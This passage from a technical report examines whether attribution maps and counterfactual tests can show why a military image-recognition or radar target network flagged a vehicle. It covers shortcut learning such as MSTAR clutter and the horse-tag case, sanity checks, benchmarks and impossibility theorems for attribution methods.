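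Medical researchers have also tried references that look like real inputs. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour slides by comparing them with tissue from tumour-free slides. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that the reference should be a plausible image that closely resembles the original but lacks the evidence for the class. Such a reference suits a strike investigation well, because people usually ask why the system flagged this truck and not an ordinary one.

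| Reference for the truck | Question that the map then answers |
|---|---|
| Black or average-colour image | What in the whole scene, road included, raised the score? |
| The same road just before the truck arrived | What did the truck add to the scene? |
| The same truck on the same road with a flat load | What did the cylinders add to an ordinary truck? |
| The same truck and cylinders on asphalt | What did the dirt road add? |

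The recorded video may supply the empty road for free, from the same camera in the same light. But that reference hides the shortcut. The road is identical in both pictures, so it gets a share of almost zero even if the network would never have flagged the truck on asphalt. A developer who wanted to show that the network had ignored the road could choose this reference and publish an impressive map. (The developer might also choose it in good faith, since it gives a cleaner picture.)

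Investigators should therefore choose the reference based on their question, and record the choice in writing before they see any map. If the question is open, they should use at least two references, including one with the suspected shortcut and one without it. If many references are equally reasonable, such as fifty photographs of ordinary trucks, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) supports computing a map for each and averaging the maps. Averaging the photographs themselves would produce a blurred reference unlike any real photograph.

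The declaration should include the reference image, how the investigators made it and the score it receives. Readers need the score because, if the empty road already scores 0.30 for "rocket launcher", the map divides only the remaining 0.61. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to report the other assumptions, which for the truck would include the output the map explains, what replaced the hidden regions, the number of steps or masks, and the rules for passing relevance back.

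### A protocol for investigators

Investigators who hold the weights and the recorded frames can combine the methods in four steps.

1. **Replay.** They run the converted file on the recorded frames and check that it reproduces the logged scores and the alert. They then run the original 32-bit network on the same frames, because the gradient methods will need it. If the two networks disagree about the truck, investigators should rely on methods that only query the converted file.

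2. **Fix the question.** They write down the frame, the output and the reference before computing anything. The frame should usually be the one in which the truck first crossed the threshold, although a later one may be sharper. "Why did the truck score 0.91 and not 0.50?" and "Why 'rocket launcher' and not 'cargo truck'?" concern different outputs and need separate maps.

3. **Run several methods.** A reasonable set would be integrated gradients with two references and D-RISE with a fine grid, plus a version of LRP if the network is a transformer. They check that the shares or relevance add up as they should, and publish all the maps, including the unhelpful ones. Disagreement is normal: Sarpong and Commey cite tests in which different methods ranked the features behind the same prediction with a median correlation below 0.5. How often any of these methods finds the true cause is a matter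 for experiments, so at this stage the highlighted regions are only suspects.

4. **Confirm with counterfactual tests.** They edit each suspect separately and then in combination, with several fillings and with control edits elsewhere in the frame. They also test features that no map highlighted but that people have reason to suspect, such as the road. If the alert depends on an average over 15 frames, they have to make the edit in all of them and run the tracker as well. Four versions of the scene with three fillings over 60 frames come to 720 runs, which would take about ten seconds at the faster D-RISE speed. Preparing convincing edits will take people much longer. For each edit, the report should give the new scores and state whether the system would still have raised the alert.

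## What have explanations revealed about target recognition?

Textbooks often warn about shortcuts with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it sorts every photograph correctly, including those held back for testing. But it does no better than chance on a new batch. Somebody then realises that the network has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods in sunshine.

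The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions and found that they disagree about the decade, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under clouds. None leads back to an original report. Branwen suspects the story grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled raising at a talk in the early 1960s, when he suggested that a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no evidence that anyone confirmed Fredkin's suggestion. The talk may have concerned a real Army project, whose developers had already studied a filter that removes overall brightness.

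Branwen accepts that biased training data can mislead a network but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. If the problem were common, he argues, people would cite real systems that failed because of it. He is partly right, since the best documented cases come from research models, not fielded systems.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well. The classifier used an older technique than deep learning and had learned from a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source, instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern. When the researchers cut out the tag, the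 classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The same team also tested a deep network on these photographs. It did not rely on the tag, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The software added borders to make each photograph square, and around aeroplanes these borders were mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when a program grouped similar maps. The blue borders existed only in the picture that the network received, so an investigator with only a drone's original video could miss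 a shortcut of this kind.

### Ten vehicles on grass

The evidence on military targets comes mainly from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radio echoes an aircraft collects as it flies, so it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Engineers call echoes from the surrounding ground "clutter".

For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar pictures that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. Its ten classes include the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. In the usual test, networks learn from pictures taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then classify pictures taken at 15 degrees. Good networks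 classify about 99 per cent of them correctly.

The training and test pictures are so alike that a network can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites studies from 2004 and 2005 that found identical clutter in both sets. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that all the scenes are flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of the plants affect the radar echo. It also reports that the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground differs from class to class but is similar in the training and test pictures.

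*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) gives a partial reason in a table that lists three of the ten vehicles under one collection of pictures and the other seven under another. But a network that could only tell the two collections apart would have to guess one vehicle for each, so it would be right for only two of the ten classes. Shaya points out that the details that might explain the rest are not public.

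Li and colleagues measured how much eight networks relied on the ground. They split each picture into target, shadow and clutter, and used Shapley values to divide the score for the correct class among the three regions. With so few regions, the values could be calculated exactly.

| Network | Clutter (%) | Target (%) | Shadow (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 35.9 | 44.5 | 19.6 | 95.7 |
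| AM-CNN | 27.1 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 97.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0 | 40.8 | 28.2 | 92.8 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 93.1 |
| MVGGNet | 34.2 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 95.8 |
| ResNet34 | 39.4 | 34.5 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| ResNet50 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 98.2 |

The four largest networks relied more on clutter than on the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the best accuracy and relied on clutter most, while AM-CNN came third in accuracy and relied on it least. Someone choosing between these networks by their test results would not have learned which one relied most on clutter.

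The shadow's share is no cause for concern, because a shadow depends on the vehicle's height and outline. Part of the clutter's share could be legitimate too. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that radio waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground, leaving information about the vehicle in the clutter area. But most of those echoes should appear close to the vehicle, and when Shaya widened the blacked-out square around it from 64 to 96 pixels, a network learned nearly as much from what remained.

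Li and colleagues tested which features of the clutter the networks used by randomly changing the brightness of the ground, so that it no longer correlated with the target's class. The networks then relied less on the clutter, which confirms that brightness was one of the cues. The larger networks still relied on clutter, apparently on its texture.

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports, by contrast, that its own network classified the vehicles from target information only. That may be right, since networks differ so much, but it would make this network an outlier, because clutter's share was at least 27 per cent in all eight of Li's networks.

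### With the vehicle removed

Radar engineers discovered the clutter problem through ordinary experiments, about a decade before most methods for explaining image networks, including Grad-CAM, existed. These methods later helped measure the problem and show which classes it affected. Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Grad-CAM maps showed that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

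The simplest experiments remove the vehicle from the picture. In an early experiment cited by Shaya, a network learned from clutter alone and identified over 40 per cent of the vehicles. Shaya repeated the idea with a modern network that saw only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. It identified 73.3 per cent, where guessing would get 10. Another copy that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings got 98.5 per cent. Because these networks learned from masked pictures, the results show how much information the ground contains. Finding out how much of that information a network uses when the vehicle is also visible requires measurements like Li's.

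Newer data have the same problem. ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. With the vehicle removed, Shaya's network still identified 63.3 per cent when the training and test pictures came from the same scenes, although guessing would get only 2.5. Shaya then used two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. The network identified 22.8 per cent from whole pictures and 30.8 per cent when it saw only the vehicle, so the background had become misleading. An army that trains its networks on a test range and uses them elsewhere should expect something similar. (Even 30.8 per cent is poor, so the background explains only part of the failure.)

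SARATR-X had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, yet it seems to have relied more than Shaya's other network on parts of the image outside the vehicle. The two were about equally accurate in the standard tests, but SARATR-X was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate with the vehicle removed. Shaya's paper is a preprint by one researcher and tests few models, though its MSTAR results agree with two decades of earlier work.

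Shaya also found a fault that an attribution map would probably not reveal. A network learned 30 types of vehicle from two viewing angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and another ten types only from 15. When shown those ten types from 60 degrees, it identified 9 per cent of the pictures correctly and assigned nearly nine in ten to one of the other 30 types. When it had learned no vehicles from 60 degrees, it identified 22.4 per cent correctly. Apparently the network had learned that anything seen from 60 degrees must be one of those 30. The viewing angle affects the whole picture, so there is no region for a map to highlight. An investigator could still check for this fault by comparing the recorded frame's viewing angle with the angles in the training data for each class.

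Explanations can also help to check whether a flaw in a network has been fixed. *IRASNet* (2024) presents a radar network designed to ignore clutter, and compares estimated Shapley values for the target, shadow and clutter areas. The new network relied on clutter less than the networks it was compared with. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the network's designers, and a test in unfamiliar scenes would be more convincing than an attribution map.

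None of these percentages applies to a drone's camera. Current radar networks are still hard to interpret, according to *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), which tries to describe their features in terms of the physics of radar echoes.

### What DARPA tested

Specialists with plenty of time made most of these discoveries, but DARPA's explainable AI programme was mainly for the people who use a system. According to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency planned the programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 so that users could better understand, trust and manage AI systems. The call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, set two kinds of problem: classifying events in multimedia data and controlling an autonomous system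 in simulated missions.

A 2021 DARPA presentation on the National Academies website reports user studies with 12,700 participants, who preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only the decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the DARPA programme, concluded that developers must tailor explanations closely to the situation.

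These findings matter for the design of an operator's screen, but they are little help to an inquiry because people can prefer a false explanation and perform better with a rough one.

### From a habit to one strike

Researchers studied many pictures to establish that models relied on the horse tag and the MSTAR clutter, but an investigation into a strike concerns one picture. Suppose investigators collect 200 photographs of ordinary trucks on dirt roads that the network wrongly flags as rocket launchers. When they replace each road with asphalt, 140 of the trucks drop below the threshold. If another false alert of the same kind occurs, they can estimate a 70 per cent chance that it depended on the road. The road is then a likely cause, but the other 60 trucks still triggered the alert on asphalt, and this truck could be like them. A counterfactual test on the recorded frame would settle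 the question, as it did for the truck with the gas cylinders.

The 70 per cent also depends on which pictures the investigators choose for comparison. Belloni and colleagues took a network trained on whole MSTAR pictures and blacked out parts of the test pictures. The table gives the percentage of vehicles the network still identified.

| Class | Whole picture | Vehicle and clutter | Vehicle only | Clutter only |
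|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 97 | 94 | 16 | 0 |
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 100 | 98 | 6 | 70 |
| ZSU-23-4 air defence vehicle | 99 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| ZIL-131 truck | 97 | 74 | 36 | 97 |
| All ten classes | 98 | 65 | 34 | 23 |

The 23 per cent average for clutter does not describe any of these four vehicles. An investigator who relied on it would underestimate the role of clutter for a BTR-70 and overestimate it for a ZSU-23-4. Recognising the T-72 usually required both the vehicle and the clutter, so it would be wrong to name either one as the sole cause.

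The ZIL-131's 97 per cent looks like strong reliance on the ground, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to this class when it is uncertain. If so, it would also classify many empty fields as trucks. Investigators can check for this by submitting frames with no vehicle in them.

A classifier can also use different strategies within a single class. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the maps for "horse", they found four: detecting the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. If a picture has no tag, the tag can't have caused the output. A picture with both a horse and a tag has to be tested with the tag cut out. If the output is still "horse", the tag wasn't necessary for it.

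If the frame is lost, as it may be at Zaporizhzhia, the only available evidence of cause could be how the software usually selects targets. Investigators with a working copy of that drone's software could run it on pictures of gas stations, taken from a similar height and direction, and record which objects it selected and which edits to the pictures changed the selection. They could then report how often it picked a propane tank under those conditions, but not whether it picked one on 6 July.

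Inferences from one decision to the network's general behavior are just as weak. Developers who prove that a dirt road tipped the score for one truck still don't know how many other trucks are at risk, or whether a new set of training pictures would fix the fault. To find out, they have to examine many pictures, including some from places where the network has never been used.

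## Do explanations find the true cause when it is known?

A map of the invented truck might assign most of the 0.91 to the gas cylinders, but investigators couldn't check it against the true cause, because they would be using the map to find that cause. Researchers face the same problem whenever they want to know whether a method is faithful.

Early researchers judged a map by whether it highlighted what a person would look at. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that this invites confirmation bias. Readers conclude that the network used the object when the map highlights it, but when the map highlights something else, they can't tell whether the method failed or the network used something else. A map that correctly highlighted the dirt road under the truck might look like a mistake. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, add that people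 and networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, so agreement with human judgement shows only that an explanation is plausible.

Researchers have therefore tested explanations by scrambling the network's weights, deleting what the saliency map highlights, and planting a known cause. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, which were standard before vision transformers.

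### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. They used Inception v3, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

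Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network, showed no change however many layers they scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a network. Integrated gradients changed only partly. Its maps lost their pattern of positive and negative values almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the test picture, because the method multiplies each gradient by the picture's own pixel values.

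In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit's strokes as important, although the shuffled labels were unrelated to the digits' shapes.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using this test to rank methods. One of its measures of similarity contains the term

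(2 × covariance of the maps + c) ÷ (variance of map A + variance of map B + c)

where c is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different, and a method that produced only noise would pass with an excellent score. Binder and colleagues also show that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after.

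They also ran an occlusion test, replacing patches of the picture with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test.

The objection is convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but weaker against rejecting a method whose map persists when every layer is random, since the network then has no learned features to explain. (Guided backpropagation may do well in occlusion tests only because outlines tend to lie on objects, and hiding an object usually lowers the score.) Investigators can run the check on the truck by making one more map. If the cylinders still stand out after they randomize the whole network, the original map is no evidence that the network used the cylinders.

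### Removing what the map highlights

Removal tests hide the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's performance falls. But performance can also fall because the network was never trained on pictures with hidden pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such pictures, not from missing information.

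Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. For each method, they removed the 10 to 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest from both the training and the test pictures, then trained new networks from scratch. The better the map, the more accuracy should fall. Testing 18 variants of the methods on three photograph collections required 540 altered collections, with five networks trained on each.

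Removing the pixels chosen by gradient maps, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than chance.

Retraining creates its own problems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the maps. Zhou and colleagues describe how this can mislead. Suppose a network relies only on feature A, and a map correctly identifies it. If the retrained network reaches the same accuracy with feature B, the test counts the correct map as wrong. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are also a clue,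 since a truck-shaped hole still suggests a truck. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. This may explain some of VarGrad's success, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

An investigation concerns one particular network, so results from a retrained one are of little use. Investigators can still remove features without retraining, but this test can miss features that matter. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a network that responds if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the test wrongly treats it as useless. If either the cylinders or the steel rack were enough to trigger the alert, investigators would discover this only by removing both.

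### Planting the cause

Researchers can check an attribution map against a known answer by planting the cause themselves. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built images and networks with known relative feature importance and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit less important features.

However, planting a clue doesn't force a network to use it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always indicated the class, and assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures and found that it could recognise the class from either the background or the animal alone, so that assumption wasn't reliable.

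Their own design removes the alternative. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned every label by the toss of a coin, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. If r is the chance that a picture keeps its original label, then

highest expected accuracy without the alteration = max(r, 1 − r)

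With r = 0.5, that is 50 per cent, so a network that gets 95 per cent right must be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type with different pairs of species and five kinds of alteration (blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermark), and 70 per cent of them passed 95 per cent. For these networks, they measured how much of each map fell in the right place:

share = sum of |attribution| in the altered region ÷ sum of |attribution| in the whole picture

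A perfect map would score 100 per cent. A map of random numbers would score 40 per cent, because the altered regions covered 40 per cent of the picture on average. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested, with an average of 69 per cent, about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

A network with only one useful clue is artificial. The truck's score depended on both cylinders and road, and a method's rank could be different when it has to estimate how much each clue contributed. Still, that seems harder than finding a single cause, so the result is discouraging.

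### A shortcut nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests knew what the maps ought to show, but an investigator usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the investigator's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

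They trained ResNet-50 networks and a smaller six-layer design on 12,282 hand X-rays in five age groups, 5,778 knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a shortcut (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the shortcut's class. A "shortcut network" switched more than 85 per cent of the time and a "normal network" less than 10 per cent.

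The table shows how similar the maps were for the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the shortcut. The researchers read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tagged picture, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
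| Normal network, tagged picture, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network with normal network, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut network, blurred background, with the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the picture, the maps of the shortcut network highlighted it fairly well. But the maps of the normal network also highlighted it, even though that network ignored the tag. For gradient maps, the similarity fell only from 0.65 for the shortcut network to 0.56 for the normal one. A highlighted tag would therefore give an investigator a reason to suspect that the network used it, but little evidence that it did.

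The maps hardly registered the blurred background. (An appendix to the paper gives figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, and the two sets are hard to reconcile. But Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues also found the methods ineffective for artefacts that people can't easily see.)

The untagged pictures represent the engineer's position. If the two networks produce similar maps on them, the engineer has no reason for alarm. Guided backpropagation scores 0.75, which is unsurprising for a method whose maps barely change when the weights are scrambled. The other three methods score below 0.4, so their maps did differ between the two networks. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that no method reveals an unknown shortcut. The figures don't quite prove this, because none of the measures compares two normal networks. Binder's argument implies that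 noisy maps from any two networks would differ, so a low score may mean only that the maps are noisy.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations of networks with and without the shortcut. This is a fair test of whether a map contains any trace of the shortcut, but investigators of a strike can't make that comparison because they have only the network that was used.

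Investigators have one advantage over the engineer, because any shortcut that caused the alert is in the recorded frame. A map may highlight the dirt road along with several features that had no effect, and counterfactual tests can then tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to establish which networks relied on the tag, by adding it and checking whether the answer changed. But the test works only for features that somebody thinks of changing. If haze had raised the truck's score, a map probably wouldn't show it, and the investigators would have to think of haze themselves.

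The two other kinds of explanation in the study had the same limitation. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts such as the wrist, the results gave no sign that the network relied on a tag. To use TCAV on the truck, an investigator would have to collect pictures of dirt roads, which nobody would do without already suspecting the road. The other method ranks the training pictures by their influence on an output. It can expose a tag if the user starts from a tagged picture and notices that the top-ranked ones have tags too. For the truck, it might return a page of launchers on dirt roads, but the investigator might notice only the launchers.

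Software can also propose concepts by cutting pictures into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Those who saw no explanation and had no warning about shortcuts gave both the normal network and the shortcut network a median of 4. With SmoothGrad maps or TCAV results, the normal network still got 4 but the shortcut network got 3. The explanations therefore raised some doubt about the shortcut network, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had been warned about shortcuts and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut network, giving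 it a median of 2. Those who had been warned and saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3.

Researchers sometimes find shortcuts they did not suspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse pictures this way, but they could compare maps of many pictures. An investigator with only one frame cannot. The planted shortcuts were also unusually strong, since they could change a network's answer by themselves. A weaker influence, such as a road that raises a score from 0.74 to 0.91, is probably harder to find.

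### Can people spot a wrong answer from its explanation?

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Nearly 1,000 participants saw either Grad-CAM maps or the explanations of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three image classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. The explanations made participants trust the predictions, including incorrect ones, but did not help them tell which were correct.

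*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's design because participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely. It also objects that the study hid the numbers showing how strongly each example matched the picture. ProtoPNet and similar classifiers use these numbers to decide, so hiding them might explain those classifiers' poor results, but this criticism doesn't apply to Grad-CAM.

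Other work supports the general finding. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but were little help in predicting its output on new pictures. They also cite a large 2021 study that found attribution maps no more effective than showing people similar training pictures.

This effect can mislead both the operator and the investigator. An operator who saw the cylinders highlighted next to the 0.91 might have trusted a false alert more. Two years later, a panel that saw the same map could conclude that the case was solved. The panel would be less likely to be misled if it also saw the counterfactual test scores and the map of a scrambled network.

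### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Current comparisons include vision transformers, for which the older rankings of explanation methods only partly hold. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. The average correlation between rankings from different networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was only 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and the larger of two EfficientViT networks, a design meant for efficient hardware.

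A common measure checks whether the brightest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three networks, but the boxes are so large that a random point would score about 0.6. When the researchers measured how much of the whole map lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same networks, with chance at 0.18. It scored only 0.27 on the larger EfficientViT, a kind of network that a drone's small computer might well run.

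Even the stricter measure assumes that the network's decision depends on the object. If the alert for the truck depended largely on the road, the map that showed this most accurately would get one of the worst scores.

The usual measure of faithfulness was useless in its standard form. It hides small random sets of pixels, here 20 times per picture, and correlates the change in the output with the attribution of the hidden pixels. Every method averaged close to zero on every network, and a statistical test found no difference between methods (p = 0.57). For a single picture, the results varied by about 0.23, which is the spread that chance alone produces with 20 trials (1/√19). Each set contained less than half a per cent of the pixels, so hiding it probably changed the output too little to measure. The *HiLRP* paper reports the same noise in a later comparison of 14 methods on ten networks.

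Two other papers use removal tests. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out a picture's 196 patches one by one, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and scores a method by the difference between the two curves. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) covers models that answer questions about pictures. In the insertion version of its test, the parts a method highlighted are put back into a blank picture step by step, and the method scores well if the model's confidence in its answer recovers quickly.

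| Source | Measure | Best method | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Explainability Transfer?* | Share of the map within the object's outline, averaged over eight networks | VarGrad, 0.50 | Grad-CAM 0.49, SmoothGrad 0.42, gradient 0.36 |
| *What Helps---and What Hurts* | Patch removal, ImageNet | BiCAM, 0.38 | AGCAM 0.37, LRP 0.34, attention rollout 0.27 |
| *Tracing the Evidence* | Insertion, wrong answers only | VTRACE, 0.59 | AttnLRP 0.57, attention rollout 0.53 |
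| *HiLRP* | Relevance adds up, and map agrees with Shapley values | HiLRP | No other method passed on every type of network |

The leads are mostly small, and BiCAM and HiLRP come from the researchers who ran the comparisons. VarGrad led narrowly, but on one vision transformer its maps changed enormously for a few pictures after slight changes to the input. Attention rollout came clearly last in the patch-removal test but in the middle of the eight methods in the insertion test. The methods in *Tracing the Evidence* scored about as well on wrong answers as on right ones, which is more useful for an investigation.

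None of these scores compares a map with a planted cause, and the rankings change from one network to the next. Investigators would learn more by testing the methods on a copy of the network they have. They could train the copy further on pictures with a planted mark and reassigned labels, as Zhou and colleagues did, and confirm with a counterfactual test that the copy relies on the mark. They could then see which methods find the mark in the copy and which also highlight it in the original network, where it should have no effect. A method that finds a watermark may still miss a dirt road, so they should plant several kinds of cause, including one that covers the whole picture, such as haze.

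## What can no after-the-fact explanation establish?

Tests with planted causes measure only existing methods, so a better method might succeed where these failed. A mathematical proof rules out some of that improvement for the family of methods that includes Shapley values and integrated gradients. Other limits would remain even with perfect methods, because the people who explain a strike may have an interest in the answer.

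### Two networks with the same attribution

Suppose investigators want to know whether the invented truck would have scored lower on a slightly darker road. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that investigators cannot rely on attribution methods that are both complete and linear to answer questions like this. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the picture minus its output for the reference, as they do in integrated gradients. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

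The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its observed value, and the reference must lie outside the range of changes in question. The networks the system might contain must include some that behave in either of the disputed ways within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Networks built from units that compute max(0, …) easily meet this last condition because the functions they compute are made of straight pieces.

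Now take any rule for telling from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls as the road gets darker. Under these conditions,

P(rule is right if the score rises) + P(rule is right if the score falls) ≤ 1

where each probability is for the network on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin does equally well, since ½ + ½ = 1.

Two simple functions show why. Let b be the road's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the picture, b is 0.5, and the reference is black.

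A(b) = b

B(b) = the smaller of 1.5b and 1 − b

| Brightness | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 (slightly darker road) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 (the picture) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 (slightly lighter road) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both functions rise from 0 at the reference to 0.5 at the picture, so completeness gives the brightness an attribution of 0.5 in both. Integrated gradients give the same result for B, because its gradient is 1.5 for the first four fifths of the path and −1 for the last fifth, which averages to 1. By linearity, the brightness still gets 0.5 in the larger models made by adding the same function of everything else in the frame to A and to B. An expert who had only the two maps could not tell these models apart, even though darkening the road lowers the output of one and raises the output of the other.

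An attribution of zero also doesn't establish that an input has no effect. The function |b − 0.25| equals 0.25 at both the reference and the picture, so the brightness gets an attribution of zero. Slightly darkening the road still lowers this function's output exactly as much as it lowers A's. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results. Those values don't establish that conclusion, though it may be true.

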